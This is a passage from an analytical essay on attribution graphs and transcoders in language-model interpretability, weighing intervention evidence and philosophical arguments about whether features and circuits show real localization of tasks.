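Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations before the output changed meaningfully. If a group of features performed a task alone, removing it should be enough to stop the task. In the acronym experiments, reversing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on "DAG", while setting it to −5 times its normal activation had a clear effect. This group has just one feature, and its influence on the answer is indirect.

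When researchers add features that were not active on a prompt, they also often need activations well above the features' usual range.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that their experiments capture those roles incompletely. We have already seen several ways this could happen. The patching range leaves out later layers, similar features may remain active, and error nodes may carry part of the same signal. Suppose a group supplies 60% of the signal for "Digital" and the other 40% arrives by routes the experimenter didn't touch. With the group multiplied by M, the total signal is

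0.4 + 0.6M

Removing the group leaves 40% of the signal, which may be enough for later layers to work normally. The signal reaches zero only when M is about −0.67, and at M = −1 it is −20% of its original value.

If this explanation is right, strong interventions are needed because the group is only part of what performs the task. Localizing the task in the group would then be incomplete rather than wrong.

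A less favourable explanation is that reversing a feature puts a vector into the model that the feature would never write, and later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the feature's normal task. A transcoder feature is either inactive or positive, so no ordinary prompt gives it a negative activation. A strong enough push in almost any direction will also change the output eventually.

Controls help separate these explanations. Birardi and Paulo searched for a good strength for random features just as they did for the labelled ones, and the random features still rarely produced the intended answer, so strength alone doesn't explain the successful swaps. By default they multiplied the new entity's features by 20, but the search found that 47% of the successful swaps worked best with a multiplier near 2.4 and another 40% near 6.9. Multipliers that were too high sometimes disrupted the text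 instead of redirecting it.

Even so, searching for the best strength makes success more likely. Ameisen and colleagues also tried different layer ranges and reported the one with the greatest effect. They describe their validation as "very coarse", because they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. A graph makes much finer predictions, including how much any one feature affects any other.

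### Separable effects and separate pathways

The addition results form a double dissociation. One intervention damages the last digit and spares the magnitude, and another does the reverse. Bechtel noted, citing Plaut and colleagues, that damage to a single network can produce the same pattern, so these results don't prove that the model has two separate pathways.

The same could be true of addition. If Haiku represents numbers along a helix, as researchers have found in other models, a number's position along the axis could give its size while its angle gives its last digit. Even if the same neurons processed both, erasing the angle would change the last digit but not the size, because the intervention removes only certain directions from a vector. To show that the pathways are also separate in the underlying model, researchers would need evidence that different neurons or weights compute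 the two results.

The dissociation isn't perfect either, since the magnitude path stayed only "mostly" intact. Bechtel reports an argument from Guy van Orden and colleagues that the search for pure cases, in which one ability fails and the other is untouched, may never end. A researcher can always attribute a small effect on the second ability to an imprecise lesion. Similarly, someone convinced that Haiku has two pathways could attribute any leftover effect to imperfect features.

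Complex localization requires only that parts perform different tasks, not that their pathways be fully separate. Bechtel still infers this difference in tasks from a double dissociation. On his view, the results for 36 + 59 support the claim that different parts find the last digit and estimate the size of the sum, even if they share some components.

### From one layer to the next, and further

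A handful of well-chosen prompts can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Of three measures, a feature's total influence in the graph, including indirect paths, best predicted the change, followed by its direct arrow to the output and then the strength of its activation.

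They then tested pairs of features. For each source feature, they used constrained patching to remove what it wrote in its own layer and the next two, and measured how much the features it influences changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the graph ranked every pair in the correct order of importance, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to the measured one.

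The result is encouraging, especially because the researchers removed features rather than reversing them. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse. But the researchers didn't consider whether effects were positive or negative, and a ranking gives little information about their size. Some pairs also have direct arrows, which made the experiment nearly certain to find an effect for them. The correlation could be lower for pairs with only indirect influence.

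The most demanding test compared the whole internal states of the 18-layer model and its local replacement model. The researchers fixed attention in both models, made the same change at one token position, and compared the effects in later layers. They tried changes along random directions, changes along directions that features read, and changes to features in earlier layers. They consider the third kind the most realistic, because random directions may hardly matter to the model and the transcoder is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

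If u is the resulting change in the underlying model and r is the change in the replacement model, the two measures are

cosine similarity = (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

normalized error = ‖r − u‖² / ‖u‖²

Similarity measures whether the predicted and actual changes point in the same direction, and error also takes their size into account. A perfect prediction has a similarity of 1 and an error of 0, while predicting no change gives an error of 1. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4.

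These two figures are consistent, because if u and r have the same length, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A typical prediction is therefore about the right size but points roughly 37 degrees away from the true change. This is far better than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the replacement model already gets a substantial part of the change wrong after one layer.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets worse gradually, but its size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalization is the cause. If a change doubles a vector's length, the underlying model divides by a number twice as large, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one, so its next layer receives values twice as large as they should be. A prediction with the right direction but three times the right size has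 an error of 4, which is worse than predicting no change.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately, but in the largest ones, the predicted directions of perturbation effects were slightly less faithful and the predicted sizes were worse. We would expect these predictions to improve if larger dictionaries were steadily getting closer to the model's real parts. Per-layer transcoders had similar scores for direction. Their errors were smaller one layer after the perturbation but, in the largest dictionaries, grew slightly faster after that.

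In these results, the features pass the test of weak interactions, which Simon called near-decomposability, over one layer or a few, but do much worse over many. At short range, a researcher can study a feature on its own and predict its effects reasonably well. Over many layers, the prediction depends on how a large number of other features respond, and small mistakes about each add up.

The long-range failure could arise because the model's parts interact strongly or because the transcoder divided the model into the wrong parts, and the experiment can't tell us how much each contributes. The exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features would produce the same kind of failure, because a CLT that merged the steps would mispredict the effect of interrupting them. In either case, a long path in a graph needs to be tested with its own intervention, even if every step looks sound.

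The successful case studies are consistent with this because researchers chose mechanisms that were clear in the graph, made large changes to whole groups of features, and looked for a particular effect on the output. An intervention can pass that test even if the graph mispredicts most of the other changes inside the model.

### Tests on other models

Few researchers outside Anthropic have tested CLT graphs against a known mechanism. In their 2026 review of earlier work, Draye and colleagues describe applications of CLTs as limited and mention two, including a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire.

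Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the prompt. For every starting year, they then calculated how strongly the graph's most influential features promoted each possible completion.

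The match was partial. Several features promoted large numbers, as expected, but one fairly influential feature promoted small ones. The most influential feature for the answer "18" hardly took the starting year into account, favouring years above 60 even when the war began in 1790. Other features were extremely narrow, including one that affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire compares these narrow features to special-case lookups, and nothing in the 2023 account is as similar to a lookup.

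The differences don't prove the CLT wrong, because Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Goodfire also measured what each feature writes towards the output without intervening on the model. Still, if the 2023 account is right, the CLT has broken a general comparison into special cases, as it may have done with addition.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests indirect effects more directly. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". In the graphs, "accountant" features activate features for saying "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the "accountant" features by 5 made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not.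 The interventions had almost no effect on sentences where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. Removing the "accountant" features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the right article's probability as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, as the graphs indicate. This is strong evidence for a chain of at least two steps, though freezing all the others at once doesn't show which features form the middle.

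Their experiment on rhyming couplets showed that features can also influence a word a line later, though the interventions were strong. By trial and error, they settled on multiplying the original rhyme features by −3 and those for the new rhyme by 7. Both experiments used per-layer transcoders, so they support the general method more than CLTs in particular. They are also not fully independent, since Ameisen led the work on the original method.

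Shabalin and Piotrowski say that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own, and that perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. They assess the whole replacement model by how closely its output probabilities and most likely tokens match the original's. A close match on ordinary text doesn't show that the two models would respond the same way to a perturbation.

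Bushnaq and colleagues describe a check that compares three ways of replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders, without labeling features or choosing which ones to change. Researchers can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all while giving each transcoder the original model's vectors, or replace them all and give each transcoder inputs that include the errors of earlier ones. A reconstruction that exactly copied every MLP's computation would do about equally well in all three. A transcoder that has only learned to match outputs on familiar vectors should do worse in the third, because accumulated errors make its inputs unlike its training data.

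## Whether the vocabulary of features and circuits claims more than the graphs show

Researchers use interventions to test the arrows in an attribution graph, but most readers learn what the parts do from their names. A path from "Digital" through "say DA_" to "say DAG" looks like a series of specialized steps even before anyone has tested it. If the names suggest more division of labour than the experiments have established, even careful experiments won't keep readers from believing it.

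### The words and the hedges beside them

Ameisen and colleagues describe features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, their tools to a microscope, and the map of connections between features to a neuroscientist's "wiring diagram" of the brain. Many feature labels name an action, such as "say Austin" or "can't answer".

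Comparisons to cells, microscopes and wiring diagrams suggest parts that exist independently of the researcher. Researchers decide which features belong to a supernode, whereas a cell's membrane marks its boundary. A microscope shows cells that were already there, but a transcoder has to learn its features, and two training runs can produce mostly different ones. An attribution graph covers only the influence that features had while the model processed one prompt, so it leaves out the unused connections that a wiring diagram would include.

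Both papers hedge on most of these points. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the comparison with cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", since cells are well defined and the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. They only hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation, and they call their labels "very rough interpretations". Ameisen and colleagues put "connectome" in quotation marks and add that it would describe the replacement model but not necessarily the underlying one. They also acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally.

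The caveats are less prominent than the terms they qualify. The warning about cells is in a footnote, and the remark about local validity is in a survey of related work. Lindsey and colleagues include a frank note on limitations before their first case study, but the boxes in the diagrams contain only the labels.

Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", while other researchers call them "latents". They prefer "feature", which recalls the "feature detectors" of neuroscience, because they think it better captures the units' computational role. The name therefore already implies that each unit has such a role.

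The word "circuit" has come to imply less than it once did. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it first meant a part of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Many researchers now use it for any part of a network whose edges come from attributions or interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose components and interactions jointly contribute to a behaviour. The weights of the small memory network also contribute jointly to its behaviour, although none of them has a task of its own. Under this definition, a researcher can call something a circuit without claiming any localization, but a reader who thinks of a radio circuit will imagine components that each do one job.

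### Labels that turned out to be wrong

The best-documented labeling mistakes come from addition, where researchers can check a label against all 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues mistook the 6 + 9 feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. They also had trouble distinguishing features that track a sum's approximate size at different scales, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in their data.

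Similar mistakes are harder to catch outside arithmetic, because nobody can list every harmful request the way one can list every sum. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse there. They suspect that broad labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" group together features that have specialized roles at different depths of the model. If they are right, the model's division of labour is finer than the diagrams suggest.

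A label can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that are active just before a certain word but make that word less likely. One such feature is active when Haiku is about to write "Austin". Someone who saw only the texts where this feature is active might well label it "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

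Checking which tokens a feature promotes would catch that mistake, but it might not catch the one about 6 + 9, because that feature does promote answers ending in 5. The automatic labels of Patel and colleagues have the same weakness, since they are also based on example texts and promoted tokens.

### The case for complex localization

The most favourable reading takes the labelled diagrams at face value. It rests on three premises:

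1. A system is a complex localization if its parts perform different tasks and pass their results forward.
2. The groups of features in an attribution graph perform different tasks in the underlying model.
3. Within a single run, influence only goes forward.

The transformer's design guarantees the last of these, so the argument depends on whether the groups have different tasks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2026) applies Bechtel and Richardson's heuristics to deep networks and, like them, asks researchers to show that something in the system performs each task they assign.

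Rabiza's examples are curve detectors in an image model and features from sparse autoencoders, but the same requirement applies to attribution graphs. A transcoder supplies the parts, and their labels describe the tasks. Researchers need interventions to show that each part performs the task its label describes.

Lindsey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of this kind. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. They replaced each group in turn. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the request. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite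 of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer.

It would be surprising if three groups without separate tasks could be exchanged like this. The synonym features did have to be set to six times their activation on the English prompt, which is unnaturally strong, although the effect began at about four times in all three languages.

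The feature for 6 + 9 also does the same addition in texts that don't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and the last digits to add are 9 and 6. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements where the next time depended on adding a 6 and a 9.

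Other results are less tidy. In the three-language experiment, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also found several different mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, and say these are only sometimes modular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise lists the parallel use of different mechanisms as one way language models differ from human cognition.

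Localization is compatible with parallel and overlapping paths. Bechtel defends a weak modularity, in which parts make different contributions but share information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules, by contrast, work largely in isolation from the rest of the mind. Bechtel accuses Guy van Orden and colleagues of considering only two extremes, fully isolated processing streams and a system in which everything depends on everything else. Someone who objected to attribution graphs only because they contain many overlapping paths would make the same mistake.

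But weak modularity is a defence of integrated systems, so it supports the claim that the parts have different tasks without supporting complex localization in particular. For the macaque's visual system, Bechtel also had both a map of the connections between regions and recordings from cells within them. In an attribution graph, the parts and their connections both depend on one trained transcoder, so independent tests matter more.

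An experiment on mice, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), suggests one such test. Researchers silenced a brain area that prepares movements. When they briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, its normal activity soon returned, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The contrast indicated two partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other. In Haiku, a researcher could block the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", then the more direct path, and then both. If either path alone were enough to produce the answer, blocking them one at a time would not reveal that both contribute.

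Rabiza describes an even stronger test, recomposition, in which researchers rebuild the mechanism from their explanation of it. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how an image model detects curves, then used that explanation to set the weights of a blank network by hand. The artificial curve detectors closely resembled those the original model had learned in training.

A replacement model can reproduce the model's outputs without passing this test, because its weights come from training and would work equally well if every label were wrong. Cammarata and colleagues, by contrast, had only their explanation to build from. A comparable test for addition would be to build a small network by hand from the diagram of lookup-table features and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the model.

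Even a correct localization could be too large to be useful. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that a map of a neural network's components would be insufficient because the network's functional units are tiny, simple and very numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers have since found larger units, such as features and circuits. These larger units help, but Lindsey and colleagues still conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully.

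### The case for distributed processing

A sceptic could grant everything in the graphs and still deny that they localize anything. The argument has two premises:

1. A unit has no task of its own if what it contributes depends on the rest of the system.
2. In a language model, the contributions of both neurons and features depend on the rest of the system.

On this view, researchers have found distributed processing and described it in words that belong to localization.

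Silberstein and Chemero give the argument its philosophical background. In a follow-up to their joint paper, Silberstein argues that most complex biological systems violate decomposition and localization because their parts depend on context and on constraints from the whole. He insists that this is a fact about the systems, not a product of scientists' formal models. Both works concern biology, so they bear on language models only by analogy.

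Silberstein also poses a dilemma for defenders of mechanistic explanation. If mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localization, many complex systems don't have one. If it doesn't require them, almost any causal account counts as mechanistic and the term is no longer useful. A similar dilemma applies to "circuit". If a circuit needs parts with their own tasks, researchers have to establish those tasks before using the word. If it needs only nodes that jointly affect an output, finding a circuit gives researchers little information about how the work is divided.

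However, the first premise is too strong. An enzyme catalyses its own reaction even though its rate depends on the rest of the cell. To decide whether a feature has a task, we need to know what about it changes with context.

Lindsey and colleagues describe how Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". Features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but other features respond to the remaining step, and later ones use the 9 in the multiplication. The features for 4 + 5 perform the same computation here as in a simple sum, and only the use of their result changes. Labelling them "say 9" would be wrong in this prompt, but the localization would still be correct.

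Context can also affect which part of a feature's meaning matters. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. The legal side is irrelevant to naming the state capital but could matter in a different prompt. Lindsey and colleagues still regard such features as having a consistent meaning. It is harder to assign the feature a single fixed task, since neither "Texas" nor "Texas law" describes what it does in both prompts.

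The ecologist Richard Levins gave a different reason to expect trouble when he distinguished three kinds of system. An aggregate system is little more than the sum of its parts, as with the mass of a pile of stones. In a composed system, such as a radio, the arrangement matters, but engineers can study each component by itself. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may not be obvious what they are. Wimsatt adds that evolved systems in particular may need several complementary decompositions.

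A language model seems to belong with the evolved systems, although neither author applied the idea to language models. Training adjusts all its weights together, so none of its parts ever had to work alone. The word "circuit", by contrast, comes from electronics, where engineers assemble systems from components made separately. If Wimsatt's point carries over, lookup tables and a helix should both be useful decompositions of the same addition, and neither would be the model's only set of parts.

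A system with several decompositions may still be localized. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separate training runs of an autoencoder can produce different features that occupy the same subspaces, meaning the same sets of directions taken together. The individual features may be arbitrary while the subspace as a whole performs a stable task. The localization would then be real but coarser than the labels suggest.

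The experiments with three languages are also hard to reconcile with the strong claim that no part has a task.

Hu and colleagues describe a neuroscience finding that suggests a better test. Researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. The equivalent for Haiku would be to remove all the features labelled "Texas" and check whether the vectors still carry the state's identity and whether later layers use it. If both were true, the labelled features would be only the most visible part of a more widely distributed representation. The check on later layers is necessary because, as Hu and colleagues stress, a model may represent information that it never uses.

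*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) recommends building localization into a model's design, rather than changing the vocabulary used to describe models. It treats localization as a matter of degree and holds that a system is more interpretable the more it supports localization. Such a design would give researchers less to infer after training.

### Categories that come from the researcher

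Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, which examines Anthropic's two papers from the standpoint of human–computer interaction. They describe the labels and supernodes as "ontological scaffolds", categories that people provide to make sense of the model. They also use the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's idea of an inscription error, in which someone imposes categories on a system and then reads them back as if they were a discovery.

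The vocabulary of features and circuits risks claiming more than the graphs show, because researchers choose the supernodes by hand. Pafla and colleagues attribute the need for these groups partly to training the transcoder to be faithful to the model, which they say splits features in ways people can't interpret. Experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the transcoder itself causes at least some of the splitting. That would strengthen the objection, because the method would be creating some of the structure before anyone chose a label.

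Still, a category that existed only in the researcher's mind would probably fail the experiments. When researchers activate the features they call "synonym" features, Haiku produces a Chinese synonym, which the label alone could not cause. The researchers also found things they had not assumed, such as the separate path for a sum's approximate size, and they had to give up the label "sum ending in 5" when the data contradicted it. These results show that the categories capture something about the model, but other categories might capture it equally well.

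### The case for localization in the replacement model only

A more cautious reading places the division of labour in the replacement model and treats it as a hypothesis about the underlying one. Its premises are hard to dispute:

1. An attribution graph gives the exact connections among the units of the local replacement model.
2. Two systems can produce the same output by different mechanisms.

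A graph alone therefore cannot establish a localization in the underlying model. Lindsey and colleagues agree, saying that attribution graphs generate hypotheses. They write that the Dallas graph shows the *replacement* model performing two-step reasoning, and they attribute the same reasoning to Haiku based on interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

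*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a way to state this position precisely. It treats any explanation as a surrogate for the system and judges it by how well it answers causal questions. In simplified notation, the risk of an explanation e is

R(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(q(C), Sₑ(q)), summed over the questions q

Here μ(q) is the weight given to a question, q(C) is the true answer for the system C, Sₑ(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation, and D measures the difference between the two.

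The invented Copenhagen and Denmark example shows why the choice of questions matters. The merged feature gave a wrong prediction only when an experimenter erased the Denmark signal, predicting 1.75 instead of 1.25. If D is the squared difference, the error on that question is 0.25. The risk is then 0.025 if the question gets a tenth of the total weight, and zero if it is left out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, meaning the evidence fits more than one explanation.

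Wimsatt warns about a similar mistake in biology. Scientists often approximate a nonlinear relationship with a linear one, then forget the conditions under which the approximation holds, so the parts seem to contribute separately to the whole. In his words, "The models are aggregative all right, but the phenomena aren't." His example is the Taylor series, a local approximation that people might mistake for a global truth. Ameisen and colleagues also compare their local replacement model to a Taylor series. The arrows in that model add up exactly because the researchers have fixed attention and normalization, so the fact that they add up isn't evidence that the underlying model's parts contribute separately.

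The cautious reading is still not cautious enough in one respect, because a feature's label is a hypothesis about the replacement model as well as the original language model. Researchers built the replacement model from its features, so it certainly contains them, but the features may not perform the tasks their labels describe. For example, Ameisen and colleagues were wrong about what the feature for 6 + 9 did in the replacement model.

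The cautious reading also can't fully explain Haiku. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses their definition, under which a valid explanation must refer to real entities within the model and trace a continuous causal chain, among other conditions. A feature that exists only in the transcoder is not a real entity within the model, and an error node interrupts the causal chain. By this standard, a graph explains the underlying model only where other evidence connects its parts to that model.

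Interventions supply some of that evidence, but they more easily show that a part matters than what it does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird soon sings normally again. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect did not reveal the region's own function.

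### Watt's governor and the names of parts

Bechtel's discussion of the steam engine offers a possible defence of the labels. He points out that explaining Watt's governor requires a change of vocabulary. We say that the whole device regulates speed, but that its arms move outwards under centrifugal force. To connect the two descriptions, we have to explain how the angle of the arms helps to control the speed. Bechtel draws the same lesson for the brain. He argues that researchers should find out what its parts do, and not assume that their tasks match the things people do with their brains.

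When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. By Bechtel's reasoning, this mismatch doesn't count against the graph, since the parts of a system need not perform the steps that we, or the model, would list for the whole task.

The same reasoning counts against many of the labels, because they describe parts of the model in terms that suit the whole. "Say Austin" and "can't answer" describe things that Haiku does in a conversation. Applying them to features is like calling the governor's arms a "speed checker". Bechtel follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in comparing the components of a mechanism to homunculi, little agents that each perform one operation. He therefore doesn't object to giving parts jobs, but he wants each job described in terms that suit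 the part.

Researchers can translate some feature labels into descriptions of what the features do. "Say DAG" means that the feature's output raises the logit of "DAG", which anyone can check from its decoder vectors. "Harmful request" is harder to translate. Researchers can list texts where such features are active and some of the features that feed into them, but these lists don't explain what each feature computes.

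The mistake about 6 + 9 came from skipping this step. Ameisen and colleagues had named the feature after the number the model was about to write, which describes the whole system's output. The corrected label names the combination of digits that the feature itself detects. It also accounts for the feature's activity in a citation of *Polymer*, where nobody had asked Haiku to add anything.
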